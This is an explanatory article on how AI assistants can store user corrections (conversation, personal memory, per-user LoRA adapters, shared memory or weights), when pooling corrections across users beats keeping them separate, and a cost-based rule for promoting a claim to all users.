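# Should a User's Correction Change an AI Model for One User or for Everyone?

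## User corrections and the places an AI system can store them

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude often tell them that an answer was wrong, or was not what they wanted. A *correction* is any message or action by which a user marks an output as wrong or unwanted, whether or not the user is right. The system can keep the correction for that user alone, or the company behind it can let the correction change the answers that other people get. Four examples show why one policy will not suit every case:

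- "My cardiologist is Dr Vasquez." This is a fact about one person's life and of no use to anybody else.
- "Use metric units." This is a preference. Millions of people share it and millions do not.
- "That function was renamed in version 3." This holds for every programmer on version 3 of the software library in question, and misleads anyone still on version 2.
- "This medicine is safe with alcohol." Suppose that this one is false. It endangers the user who believes it, and would endanger many more people if the system repeated it to them.

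The *scope* of a stored correction is the set of users and situations to which it applies. The right scope for the cardiologist's name is one user. The medicine claim should apply to nobody, not even the user who typed it, because a saved false belief can lead a model to agree with it later. A correction may also apply to a user only in some situations. For example, someone who wants metric units in recipes may still want altitudes in feet.

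### Five places to keep a correction

AI assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text. A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and *fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set. Once a company releases a model, the weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a model during a chat doesn't change its weights, and that the system appears to remember because it consults a separate database.

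The simplest place to store a correction is the current conversation. The model receives the earlier messages each time it answers, so a correction such as "use metric units" can keep working until the chat ends.

*Personal memory* is text that the system saves from one user's conversations and adds to the model's input in that user's later sessions. Typically, a model extracts short notes from recent conversation and software stores them. When the user asks something new, the software searches for relevant notes and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

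A *per-user adapter* stores the correction in a small set of extra weights that the system loads only for that user, while the main model stays fixed. The adapter is often a LoRA (low-rank adapter), which leaves a large table of the main model's weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares a LoRA to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is fine for small changes but cannot turn the cookbook into a repair manual.

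*Shared memory* is text, stored outside the model's weights, that several users' agents can read. An agent is an AI system that takes actions such as editing files. The users may be a team of five or all of a company's customers. *Shared weights* are the main model's weights, which serve every user. A company changes them by fine-tuning the model on the corrections it has collected and releasing the result. Companies usually do this every few weeks or months, though the maker of the coding editor Cursor updates models far more often.

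| Place | Whom it affects | How long the effect lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | One user, in one chat | Until the chat ends | Say otherwise, or start a new chat |
| Personal memory | One user, in later chats | Until someone edits or deletes the entry | Delete the entry and any other copy of the information |
| Per-user adapter | One user | Until the company replaces the adapter or the main model | Discard the adapter; removing one correction generally means retraining it |
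| Shared memory | Every user whose agent reads the store | Until someone edits or deletes the entry | Delete the entry; work that agents have already done with it remains |
| Shared weights | Every user of the model | Until later training overrides it | Retrain, or go back to an earlier version and lose its other improvements |

According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user who withdraws permission for training can stop future runs from using stored chats, but the data stays in models already trained and in training already under way. Text is also easier to carry over to a new model than personal weights are. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long inputs and written notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and it describes each new model inheriting its predecessor's notes and compressing them. A personal set of weights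 would probably need retraining at every release.

An AI system may store a correction and still not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used cases in which developers had corrected coding agents to build 29 checks of whether six models respected those preferences in later tasks. The agents failed 68.4% of the checks with no stored rules and 57.5% with Mem0, a memory system for agents. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's adherence to preferences was 71.3% in 2026, up from 55.3% the year before, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

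### How often corrections are wrong, ambiguous or a matter of taste

Users often correct AI systems. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. In ordinary chat, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 109 conversations message by message and found that feedback made up more than half of what users wrote at later turns. Little of it was praise. Users rephrased the request, asked for missing information, said the answer was wrong, or said it was wrong and explained how to fix it. Only the last kind of feedback spells out something a system could store as it stands.

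There is no reliable figure for the share of these corrections that are false. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Its main sample contains 1,777 conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or clearly endorsed a position the user had stated. An AI judge rated whether the assistant's stance was correct. Among users who replied to a challenge, 19.3% pushed back when the assistant was right and 23.8% when it was wrong. A user's objection is therefore weak evidence that the model made a mistake.

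Those rates also allow a rough estimate of the share of pushback directed at an assistant that was right, which is the number that matters for storage. Overall, 20.5% of users pushed back after a challenge, which implies that the judge rated about 73% of the challenges correct. On that mix, the share is about 69%. A second AI judge found a wider gap on a subsample, with pushback rates of 13.8% when the assistant was right and 26.6% when it was wrong, which would lower the share to just under 60% on the same mix. Neither estimate describes corrections in general, because in every case the assistant had already told the user that they were mistaken, and Huang counts a doubtful "are you sure?" as pushback. The split by correctness was also an unplanned analysis, and the two judges agreed only moderately.

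How often a factual objection is mistaken depends partly on how often the model was right. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), 14 models answered 70 factual questions each, and two AI judges rated about 96% of the answers correct. A user who objected to such answers at random would nearly always be wrong. But real users don't object at random, and the error rate in real conversations can be much higher. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 cases and found only 12 replies with factual claims, but 9 of the 12 contained at least one error. One user, an expert on Italian comics, challenged the model until it produced a fabrication. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the factually correct replies propaganda. A system cannot easily distinguish these two users by their objections alone.

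Many corrections state what one user wants, which is neither true nor false. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a model to judge whether each piece of negative feedback in a set of real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model judged that 47.9% should. The rest was typically feedback like that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A human reviewer checked 165 of the judgments, accepted 86.1%, rejected 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to assess the others. So about half of this feedback should apply only to the user who gave it, whether or not it is accurate.

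The widely relevant half of the feedback is useful. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the faulty answers, it resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases without seeing the feedback and in 89% with it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. These figures are approximate because human annotators often disagreed with the AI judge about whether a real complaint had been resolved. Feedback also helped both models fix answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, and on those the annotators and the judge agreed well.

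Ambiguous instructions also make it hard to tell whether a correction should apply to other users. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected coding agents. They traced 15.36% to instructions that were ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, and could not determine a cause for another 26.85%. Causes were hard to assign, and two human annotators gave the same label only 65% of the time. In one case, a developer asked for pagination and the agent built infinite scroll, but the developer had wanted numbered pages. Someone else who types the same request may well want infinite scroll, and a system that shared the first developer's correction would then fail them. Zhou and colleagues' software avoids activating a rule while its meaning or scope remains unclear.

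### Stated and implied preferences

Some of the ambiguity arises because users correct a single answer without stating a general rule. If the model writes "5 miles" and the user replies "that's 8 kilometres" rather than "use metric units", the system must guess whether to use metric units in other answers too.

In *AdaMem*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how much that guess hurts performance. Their system keeps *memory policies*, short written rules about which information to save from conversations with each person in a user's life. For example, the user might want it to save a manager's final decisions and an engineering colleague's technical conclusions. They tested the system on five invented stories, each ten weeks long with six recurring characters. At the end of each week, the system answered ten questions, a simulated user gave the right answer to any it got wrong, and the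 system revised its policies. In the explicit version, the correction also stated what the user wanted remembered. In the implicit version, the system had to infer this from the questions and the right answers.

With explicit corrections, the match between the learned policies and the intended preferences rose from 53.3% in the first week to 95.0% in the tenth. With implicit corrections, it reached 63.3%. Of the system's substantive changes after implicit corrections, 46.1% moved a policy away from the user's preference and only 37.1% moved it closer. The effect on the final answers was smaller and depended on the model that wrote the memories. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adaptive policies raised accuracy over Mem0 by 9.0 percentage points under explicit feedback and 1.8 points under implicit feedback. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gains were 4.4 and 2.2 points. The system also learned rules more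 easily than it followed them. Even under explicit feedback, it left out only about a fifth of the details that the user did not want saved.

These preferences concern what to remember, and the users were simulated, so the percentages may not apply to other corrections. Still, if a system gets the direction wrong this often when it infers a general rule from one person's corrections, applying the rule to other users would give them a preference that nobody had expressed.

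### False promotion and missed promotion

*Promotion* means moving a correction from one user's store to a shared memory or to the shared weights. A *false promotion* is the promotion of a correction that is wrong, outdated or true only for some users, such as sharing the medicine claim or imposing metric units on everybody. A *missed promotion* is a failure to promote a correction that would have helped others, as when each programmer on version 3 has to report the renamed function again.

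A stricter rule for setting scope makes fewer false promotions but more missed ones, unless it can draw on better evidence. In the sample from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a system that promoted all of the feedback would be wrong at least 52% of the time, and one that promoted none would withhold up to 48% of it from people who could have used it. These figures are bounds because some of the widely relevant feedback must be false. Missing the renamed function wastes a few minutes of each programmer's time, while promoting the medicine claim could kill someone, so claims about drugs need a stricter threshold than function names.

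### What the main assistants do in late 2026

ChatGPT and Claude both keep a personal memory, and both companies can use consumer chats to train later models. Separate settings control the two.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can draw on sources such as saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps like Gmail. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while OpenAI may revise details that ChatGPT takes from past chats over time. Users can correct or delete the information they find, but deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

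OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. While it is on, OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information, so a note in personal memory can influence the shared weights. Users can turn the setting off and keep their memory, but if they later click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from Business and Enterprise workspaces. It does not use temporary chats to update memory or train models.

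Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It saves notes under topics that the user can open and edit, and an edit applies to every later conversation. By default it does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, so Claude would probably not keep the name of a user's cardiologist unless the user had opted in. As with ChatGPT, a memory can remain after the chat that produced it is gone. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, and can also use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safeguards. If a user gives a thumbs rating, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on that too. It does not use incognito chats to improve its models. When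 Anthropic introduced its training setting, BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reported that the equivalent setting for Google's Gemini was already on by default.

These training controls apply to whole accounts or whole conversations. A user who mentions both the renamed function and Dr Vasquez in one chat cannot offer the first for training and hold back the second. Any sorting is left to the company. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Those steps may keep the cardiologist's name out, but they would not keep out the claim about the medicine.

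## When pooling users' corrections beats keeping them apart

A company that sorts corrections has to decide which to combine across users. Combining them gives more evidence about what users have in common but averages away their differences. This trade-off is easiest to calculate when users give their corrections as numbers.

### Local, pooled and blended estimates

Suppose an assistant writes summaries, and each user has an ideal summary length. Users correct a summary by cutting or extending it, though what one person wants varies somewhat from day to day. Each of m users makes n corrections. One user's corrections scatter around that user's ideal with variance s² (the average squared distance from the mean), and the ideals vary between users with variance t².

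*Local learning* estimates each user's ideal as the average of that user's own corrections. Averaging n independent corrections divides the noise variance, s², by n, so the expected squared error is s²/n.

*Pooling* averages all mn corrections and gives everyone the same length. The noise falls to s²/(mn), but the result is an estimate of the average ideal, and most users differ from the average. This difference adds t²(1 − 1/m), where the 1/m appears because each user is part of the average. The expected squared error is therefore

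t²(1 − 1/m) + s²/(mn).

The two methods do equally well when t²(1 − 1/m) = (s²/n)(1 − 1/m), which simplifies to t² = s²/n. Pooling is better if users vary less than this, and local learning is better if they vary more. The number of users cancels out, so adding users doesn't change which method is better. It makes pooling more accurate if pooling was already better, and less accurate if it was worse. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) derived the formulas for these errors in *Model-sharing Games* to study when organisations such as hospitals with different patients should combine their statistical models.

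A system can also blend the two estimates, with weight w on the user's own average and 1 − w on the pooled one. With many users, the error of the blend is w²s²/n + (1 − w)²t², which is smallest at

w = t²/(t² + s²/n).

A user's own corrections get more weight when users differ more or when each user has made more corrections. The table gives the expected squared errors for s² = 1, n = 5 and a very large number of users.

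| Variation between users (t²) | Local | Pooled | Best blend | Blend's weight on the user's own corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The square root of each error gives the typical miss. If one unit is 100 words, local learning in the first row misses a user's ideal length by about 45 words, pooling by 22 and the blend by 20. In the last row, the misses are 45, 89 and 40 words.

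The right choice also changes as a user makes more corrections. Local learning beats pooling once n exceeds s²/t², which takes more than 20 corrections in the first row but only two in the last. A new user has made no corrections, so the pooled estimate is the only one available.

These are averages over users, and Donahue and Kleinberg warn that someone far from the mean can do much worse. For a user in the first row whose ideal is 70 words from the average, the expected squared error is 0.49 under pooling and 0.32 under the blend, compared with 0.20 under local learning.

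Users who make many corrections also have more influence on a pooled average. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, with s² = 10 and t² = 1, two participants have 5 samples each and a third has 25. Pooling all three reduces the error of the two small participants from 2 to 1.55, but pooling only with each other would reduce it to 1.5. The large participant supplies 25 of the 35 samples, so the joint average mostly reflects that participant's value. The large participant's error rises from 0.40 to 0.41. With optimal blending, nobody loses on average by joining, although the large participants gain little. In a second example, three participants with 30 samples each reduce their error from 0.333 to 0.280 by joining a fourth with 300, whose error falls only from 0.0333 to 0.0326.

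### The theorem of the alternative

Nearly the same threshold applies to a broader class of learning problems. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies joint training in which each user's data stays with that user and each user may end up with a different model. It compares two simple methods. In *federated averaging*, a server sends a shared model to some of the users' devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the changes. In *pure local training*, each device trains its own model using only its own data.

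Their measure of how much users differ, R², is the average squared distance between the parameters that would suit each user best and the mean of those parameters. It corresponds to t². If each user has n samples, the threshold is of order 1/n. Federated averaging is minimax optimal when R² is below the threshold, and pure local training is when R² is above it. Both can be minimax optimal near the threshold.

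A method is *minimax optimal* if no other method has a smaller worst-case error, meaning the error on the hardest problem that fits the assumptions. Chen and colleagues use a looser version that ignores constant factors, so a method whose worst-case error is three times the smallest possible still counts as optimal. This is why the theorem can leave out blending. In the summary example, the best blend at most halves the smaller of the local and pooled errors, and the looser version ignores a factor of two, even though a user would probably notice it.

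The theorem also assumes that the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is bounded, smooth and strongly convex. Roughly, this means that the loss forms a bowl with a single lowest point and is neither too flat nor too sharply curved. Users must have similar amounts of data, and the constants that describe the bowl must not grow with the amount of data. The loss of a large language model is not convex, and Chen and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. Their result supports the general shape of the trade-off, but the maker of a chatbot can't use it to work out where the threshold lies.

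A developer can train on pooled corrections and on each user's corrections separately, measure the error of each approach on data kept back from training, and use the better one. This doesn't require knowing R², but it works only where the developer can measure errors. Otherwise someone has to estimate how much users differ, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to do this. They add that more sophisticated methods may do better in practice than either approach.

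### Adapting to unknown differences between users

Later work has mostly tried to match the better method without knowing in advance how much users differ. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022) starts from each user's own average and moves it towards a common centre, but by no more than a fixed distance. Users whose averages are within that distance get the centre. The method's error matches the smaller of the local and pooled errors, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If a fraction ε of users are arbitrarily different or send corrupted data, the average error rises by only about ε/n, because the centre is an average that limits the influence of outliers.

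However, the constant factors can be large. With 1,000 users and five corrections each, the distance in Duan and Wang's theorem is about 11 units, or 1,100 words in the summary example. The method would pool nearly everyone, even at t² = 0.8, where pooling has four times the error of local learning. A developer would need to choose a smaller distance by testing.

*Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (Kim, 2026) recommends that option, among others, and extends the approach to users whose data are informative about some things but not others. For example, someone who corrects only recipes gives little evidence about how they want altitudes reported. Kim's method compares users by the predictions their models make on their own data, and ignores differences in parameters that those data barely reveal. If the users are unrelated, the error is still of the same order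 as if each user's model were learned separately.

Two other methods use similarity during training, though their guarantees cover only linear problems. *Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction* (Zhang and Azizan, 2025) multiplies the error of learning alone by roughly the larger of 1/m and δ, where m is the number of users and δ runs from 0 for identical users to 1 for very different ones. At δ = 0.1, collaboration can reduce the error to about a tenth, but the bound doesn't improve beyond ten users. *Best of Both Worlds in Federated LSA* (Labbi, Mangold and Moulines, 2026) uses a simpler rule that moves each user's model partly by its own update and partly by the average of everyone's. As long as the user's own update has some weight, the model eventually reaches that user's own solution. But that weight is 1/m in the paper, so the personal part learns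 about m times more slowly. Collaboration still speeds up learning when users are similar, because the personal part has little to learn, but the delay cancels the gain when they are very different.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* that blending reaches the minimax rate, as Chen and colleagues had conjectured. Their method trains local models with a penalty for moving away from a shared one, and the strength of the penalty must suit how much users differ.

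Yu and colleagues also tested neural networks, which their theory does not cover, on image data that varied little between users. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy was 62.4% with local training and 80.4% with a single shared model. Their blend reached 73.0% at the most collaborative of three settings and did slightly worse than local training at the least collaborative. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the most collaborative blend reached 66.7%, just above the shared model's 66.1%. In the calculation above, the best blend does at least as well as either extreme, but a blend with the wrong weight can do worse.

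All of these methods draw on a single average or centre for everyone. But the correction about the renamed function is right only for version 3, so it should be shared with some users and not others. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) analyses a system in which K shared models serve M users. The system's error comes partly from how badly the K models cover the users' different needs and partly from limited data. In the software example, two models would cover those needs completely if the system knew which version each programmer used.

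In *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings*, Fermanian, Le Bars and Bellet (2026) go further and learn, for each user, how much weight to give every other user's data. They state that other people's data help only if the weighted mixture is closer to the user's true distribution than the user's own limited sample is. This generalizes the comparison of t² with s²/n.

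### Shared errors and claims that cannot be averaged

An error that all users share does not cancel out as corrections accumulate, unlike most of the error considered so far. Suppose people correct a cooking time after reading the same mistaken recipe, making every correction too high by b. The expected squared error then rises by b² under both local learning and pooling. With b = 0.5 and t² = 0.05, the local error in the table becomes 0.45 and the pooled error 0.30. Pooling still has the lower error, and the threshold is unchanged, but adding more users cannot bring the error below 0.30. Corrections that users copied from one another also provide less evidence than the same number of independent corrections.

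Testing on held-back corrections would not reveal the problem, because they contain the same error. A developer who followed the advice to train both ways and keep the better result could pick the right method and still give everyone the wrong cooking time. Only evidence from outside the corrections, such as a trial in a kitchen, would reveal the mistake.

Many corrections are also claims that are either true or false. Version 3 of the library either uses the new function name or doesn't, and a name halfway between the old and new ones would be useless. A system can average the evidence into a probability that the claim is true, but it must then decide whether to act on the claim. Squared error is a poor guide to that decision because it treats errors in either direction as equally bad. Wrongly telling people that a medicine is safe with alcohol is far worse than wrongly telling them to avoid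 drinking.

### When to promote a single claim

The following rule is an illustration, and no assistant is known to use it. Suppose that a claim is right for everyone with probability q and wrong for everyone otherwise. Promoting it to M users gives each of them a benefit g if it is right and does each of them harm h if it is wrong. Not promoting it changes nothing for them. The expected value of promotion is

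M[qg − (1 − q)h],

which is positive when q > h/(g + h). The number of users cancels again, since a larger audience multiplies the benefits and the harms equally.

If being right saves each user 1 cent and being wrong costs each user 9 cents, the claim must be more than 90% likely to be true. If the harm is only as large as the benefit, as it might be for a function name, the threshold falls to 50%. For the medicine claim, a benefit of 1 cent and an average harm of $100 per user would raise it to 99.99%.

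In the sample from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, at most 48% of feedback was right for everyone. At that rate, under the same rule, promoting all feedback unchecked would be worthwhile only if a wrong promotion did at least 8% less harm than a right one did good.

The number of users does matter in deciding how much to spend on checking. With a perfect check, the company promotes the claim only if it is right, which is worth Mqg on average. Without one, the best it can do is the larger of zero and M[qg − (1 − q)h]. The difference is the value of the check:

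M · min(qg, (1 − q)h).

With q = 0.8, g = 1 cent and h = 9 cents, the claim is below the 90% threshold, so the company should not promote it unchecked. A perfect check is worth 0.8 cents for each user the claim would reach, or $8,000 for a million users, and an imperfect check is worth less. If an expert charges $50 to settle the question, the check pays for itself at 6,250 users.

Checking a claim can be worthwhile even when the claim is probable enough to promote unchecked. At q = 0.95, promoting it to a million users has an expected value of $5,000, and a perfect check would add $4,500 by catching the one case in twenty where the claim is wrong. Checking is most valuable at the threshold, where it is worth $9,000 in this example.

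The same arithmetic applies when a claim is known to be true for some users and false for the rest. If 80% of programmers use version 3, and the benefit and harm are again 1 cent and 9 cents, the company should not give the new function name to everyone. Finding out which version each programmer uses would be worth $8,000 for a million programmers, the same as the perfect check. The risks differ, though, because a claim that is wrong for everyone harms all million programmers at once, while a mistake about who uses which version harms some and benefits others. Under the rule, the two risks are equivalent if their expected totals match. A company that particularly fears harming everyone at once would want a higher threshold for promotion as its audience grows.

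## Storing corrections for one user: memory entries, adapters and addressed edits

A correction that does not qualify for promotion can still help the user who made it. Suppose Maya asks her assistant which doctor to call about her heart medication. The assistant names the wrong one, and she replies, "No, my cardiologist is Dr Vasquez." The system can save the correction as a memory entry, train it into a per-user adapter, or write it to a few addresses in a lookup table inside the model.

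Whichever method the system uses, the correction must not bring Dr Vasquez into other users' answers or change Maya's answers on unrelated subjects, such as French grammar. An adapter that the server loads only for Maya protects other users, but it can still make her French lessons worse.

### Extracting, storing and retrieving a memory entry

A personal memory might extract the note "The user's cardiologist is Dr Vasquez" from Maya's correction. Software saves the note under her user ID, and a small model converts it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When Maya later asks "Who is my heart doctor?", the software embeds the question and retrieves the notes with the closest embeddings. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) tested a simple version of this, in which the prompt listed the retrieved facts above the question.

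Extraction can distort a correction. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which stored notes sometimes made a claim sound more certain than the user had.

Retrieval can also miss the right note. With 100 stored facts, Li's retrieval systems were nearly perfect when a question repeated the stored wording, but their accuracy fell to between 60% and 75% when the question used different wording. Indirect questions, such as where Maya should go for a heart check-up, were harder. The search found everything needed for an indirect question 62% of the time with 34 stored facts, but only 9% of the time with 1,000. But the extra facts came from other invented users with similar profiles, so the search had to pick out one person's details from many people's. A store that held only Maya's notes would probably be easier to search.

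A retrieved note can turn up in answers where it does not belong, or lead the model to agree with a false belief. *PersistBench* tests for such unwanted uses of memory, including leakage from one subject into another. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* reports that dividing the same memories into fixed subject areas reduced this leakage in six of seven models, and that flexible subject areas reduced it in all seven.

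Maya can read and delete a text note, but the system may have copied its contents into summaries. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, which deletes a message along with every memory derived from it. In one test, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the derived memories when the system had written them from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it had summarised whole sessions. Notes that each draw on only a few messages therefore make it much easier to withdraw one correction without losing others.

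### Training and loading a per-user LoRA

One sentence is too little to train on, so a system usually turns the correction into many examples first. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, propose doing this overnight. Maya's correction would go through four steps:

1. A language model reads the day's conversations three times and extracts facts, preferences and lessons from mistakes.
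2. The same model writes 20 short conversations about each item. In one, a user might ask which cardiologist to call, and the assistant would answer "Dr Vasquez".
3. Training adjusts the adapter's two thin tables, A and B, to make those answers more likely.
4. The next day, the server loads the adapter for Maya's requests, so the model computes with W + BA instead of W alone. Her input no longer needs a note about Dr Vasquez.

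Dennis and colleagues tested the pipeline on ten simulated software projects, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared it with *compaction*, in which an assistant replaces a long conversation with a summary about one-sixth as long. The table shows what percentage of 1,146 questions about the original conversations the model answered correctly.

| Subject of the question | No stored information | After three rounds of compaction | Per-user LoRA | Full original conversation |
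|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working preferences | 31.8 | 62.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Lessons from mistakes | 9.1 | 36.3 | 74.6 | 93.0 |
| Project facts | 7.7 | 31.5 | 78.2 | 89.3 |
| All questions | 11.8 | 36.8 | 80.4 | 90.1 |

The LoRA retained far more than repeated summaries. But Dennis and colleagues did not test a searchable personal memory, which could have kept each lesson word for word. They also trained a fresh adapter on all the conversations so far, so the results don't show how well an adapter retains old corrections when each night's training starts from the previous night's adapter.

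One of the paper's example lessons, that Python's standard library has no function called hmac.new(), is false. The same claim appears among the paper's example test items, so an adapter would have scored a point for repeating the mistake. The 74.6% measures how well the adapters retained the lessons, true or false.

### Writing to addressed rows

*Engram*, a model design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, adds a large lookup table to an ordinary language model. Each row of the table is a list of numbers. At each position in the text, the model puts the last two or three tokens (words or pieces of words) through several hash functions, fixed formulas that turn an input into the address of a row. The same tokens therefore always lead to the same rows. In Li's version, the model reads about 16 rows at each position.

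The model combines those rows into a list e and adds

αVe

to its internal state at that position. V is a matrix learned in training. The gate α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the rows fit the context, and when it is near 0 the model all but ignores them.

To store Maya's correction, the system takes a phrase such as "My cardiologist is Dr" and finds the rows that its last tokens lead to. It then adjusts only those rows until "Vasquez" becomes the most likely next word. In Li's test of 16 facts, writing a fact raised the gate at the end of its trigger phrase from 0.02 to 0.99 and changed nothing at any other position in the test sentences.

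The system stores Maya's altered rows outside the model, using about 88 kilobytes for 100 facts. When she sends a request, the server saves the original rows, replaces them with hers, runs the model and then restores the originals.

This method depends heavily on wording. After Li stored a doctor's name under "My doctor's name is Dr", the smallest model also completed "My physician's name is Dr" correctly. But given "Who is my doctor? Dr", it ranked 54 other tokens above the right one. Storing the fact separately under each phrasing fixed this for the phrasings tested. The model might also wrongly give the doctor's name after "My dentist's name is Dr", because that prompt ends in the same tokens as the stored phrase.

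Addressed rows also don't let the model combine facts. Li stored pairs such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked where the doctor worked. The model was right 90.6% of the time when the question happened to end in the same words as the second fact, but only 12.9% when it had to connect the two facts.

### Effects on the user's unrelated answers

DeepSeek had released code for Engram but no trained model, so Li trained four small ones. The main comparison used the largest, with 1.22 billion parameters, and 20 invented users with 34 facts each. For each user, Li stored the facts either in a LoRA or in addressed rows, then measured how well the model predicted unrelated text. Li measured this in *bits per byte*, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and the model scored about 0.73 before any facts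 were stored.

The LoRAs raised the model's error in predicting unrelated text by 1.78 on average, more than tripling it. Every user's adapter raised the error by at least 0.44. The addressed rows raised it by 0.00005.

With per-user LoRAs, the model answered 99% of direct questions about the stored facts but only 6% of indirect ones, and for 17 of the 20 users it did worse on indirect questions than the untouched model. With addressed rows alone, it answered 23% of indirect questions, about as many as the untouched model. Li then added one shared LoRA, trained on ten other users to reason from facts about a person. This raised the score to 44%, and the model did no worse than the untouched model for any user. Averaged over three training runs, this combination scored 41% and per-user LoRAs scored 7%.

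But the shared LoRA added 0.386 bits per byte on unrelated text for every user, so the figure of 0.00005 describes only the storage of facts. The complete system still does considerable damage, though much less than the per-user LoRAs did. Ordinary retrieval also did well with small stores. A model about 2.5 times larger, trained to follow instructions, answered 55% to 57% of the indirect questions when Li put retrieved facts into its prompt.

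The visible damage to reasoning largely disappeared on instruction-tuned models, the kind that assistants use. Li trained per-user LoRAs on four of them, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on indirect questions rose by 9 to 22 percentage points, and at most 20% of users had lower accuracy than without an adapter. On the 1.22-billion-parameter model, which was not instruction-tuned, average accuracy fell by 13 points and 85% of users had lower accuracy. Li argues that a capable model's own reasoning hides the damage. However, the tests on the four larger models covered only indirect questions, not loss on unrelated text, so the increase of 1.78 may not apply to them.

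The size of the adapter matters too. Li's per-user LoRAs had rank 64 (B had 64 columns and A had 64 rows), while Dennis and colleagues used rank 16. When Li varied the rank of the shared LoRA, rank 64 did 2.7 times as much damage to unrelated text as rank 16.

Dennis and colleagues chose LoRA partly because it keeps the main model's abilities intact. Removing the adapter does restore the original model exactly, but while it is loaded, BA takes part in every calculation, including those for Maya's French lessons. Li measured the harm on a small model without instruction tuning. Dennis and colleagues used a larger, instruction-tuned model, but they measured recall and did not test general knowledge, general coding ability or whether the model still refused harmful requests. A developer would need to know how much a per-user LoRA harms an instruction-tuned assistant's unrelated answers, and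 neither study measured that.

### Choosing which interactions update an adapter

Training on everything a user writes can also teach an adapter passing moods and one-off requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, score each interaction and train on only the highest-scoring 30% in each period. The score is

S = −log(p_adapter / p_base) + α log p_base.

Here p_base is the probability that the main model gives to the user's text, and p_adapter is the probability with the user's current adapter loaded. The logarithm of each is averaged over tokens. The first term gives a higher score to text that the adapter has not yet learned to predict. To keep out gibberish, the second term raises the score of text that the main model considers probable. The weight α, which is unrelated to Engram's gate, is 1 in the main experiments, so the score is 2 log p_base − log p_adapter.

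The following values are invented to show how the rule works:

| Text | log p_base | log p_adapter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and new to the adapter | −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Fluent and already learned | −2.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Garbled | −8.0 | −8.5 | −7.5 |

After each update, SPRInG scores the selected texts again and keeps up to 50 that the adapter still predicts poorly. When a new request is similar enough to any of these texts, the model makes one set of predictions with those texts in its input and one without, then averages the two.

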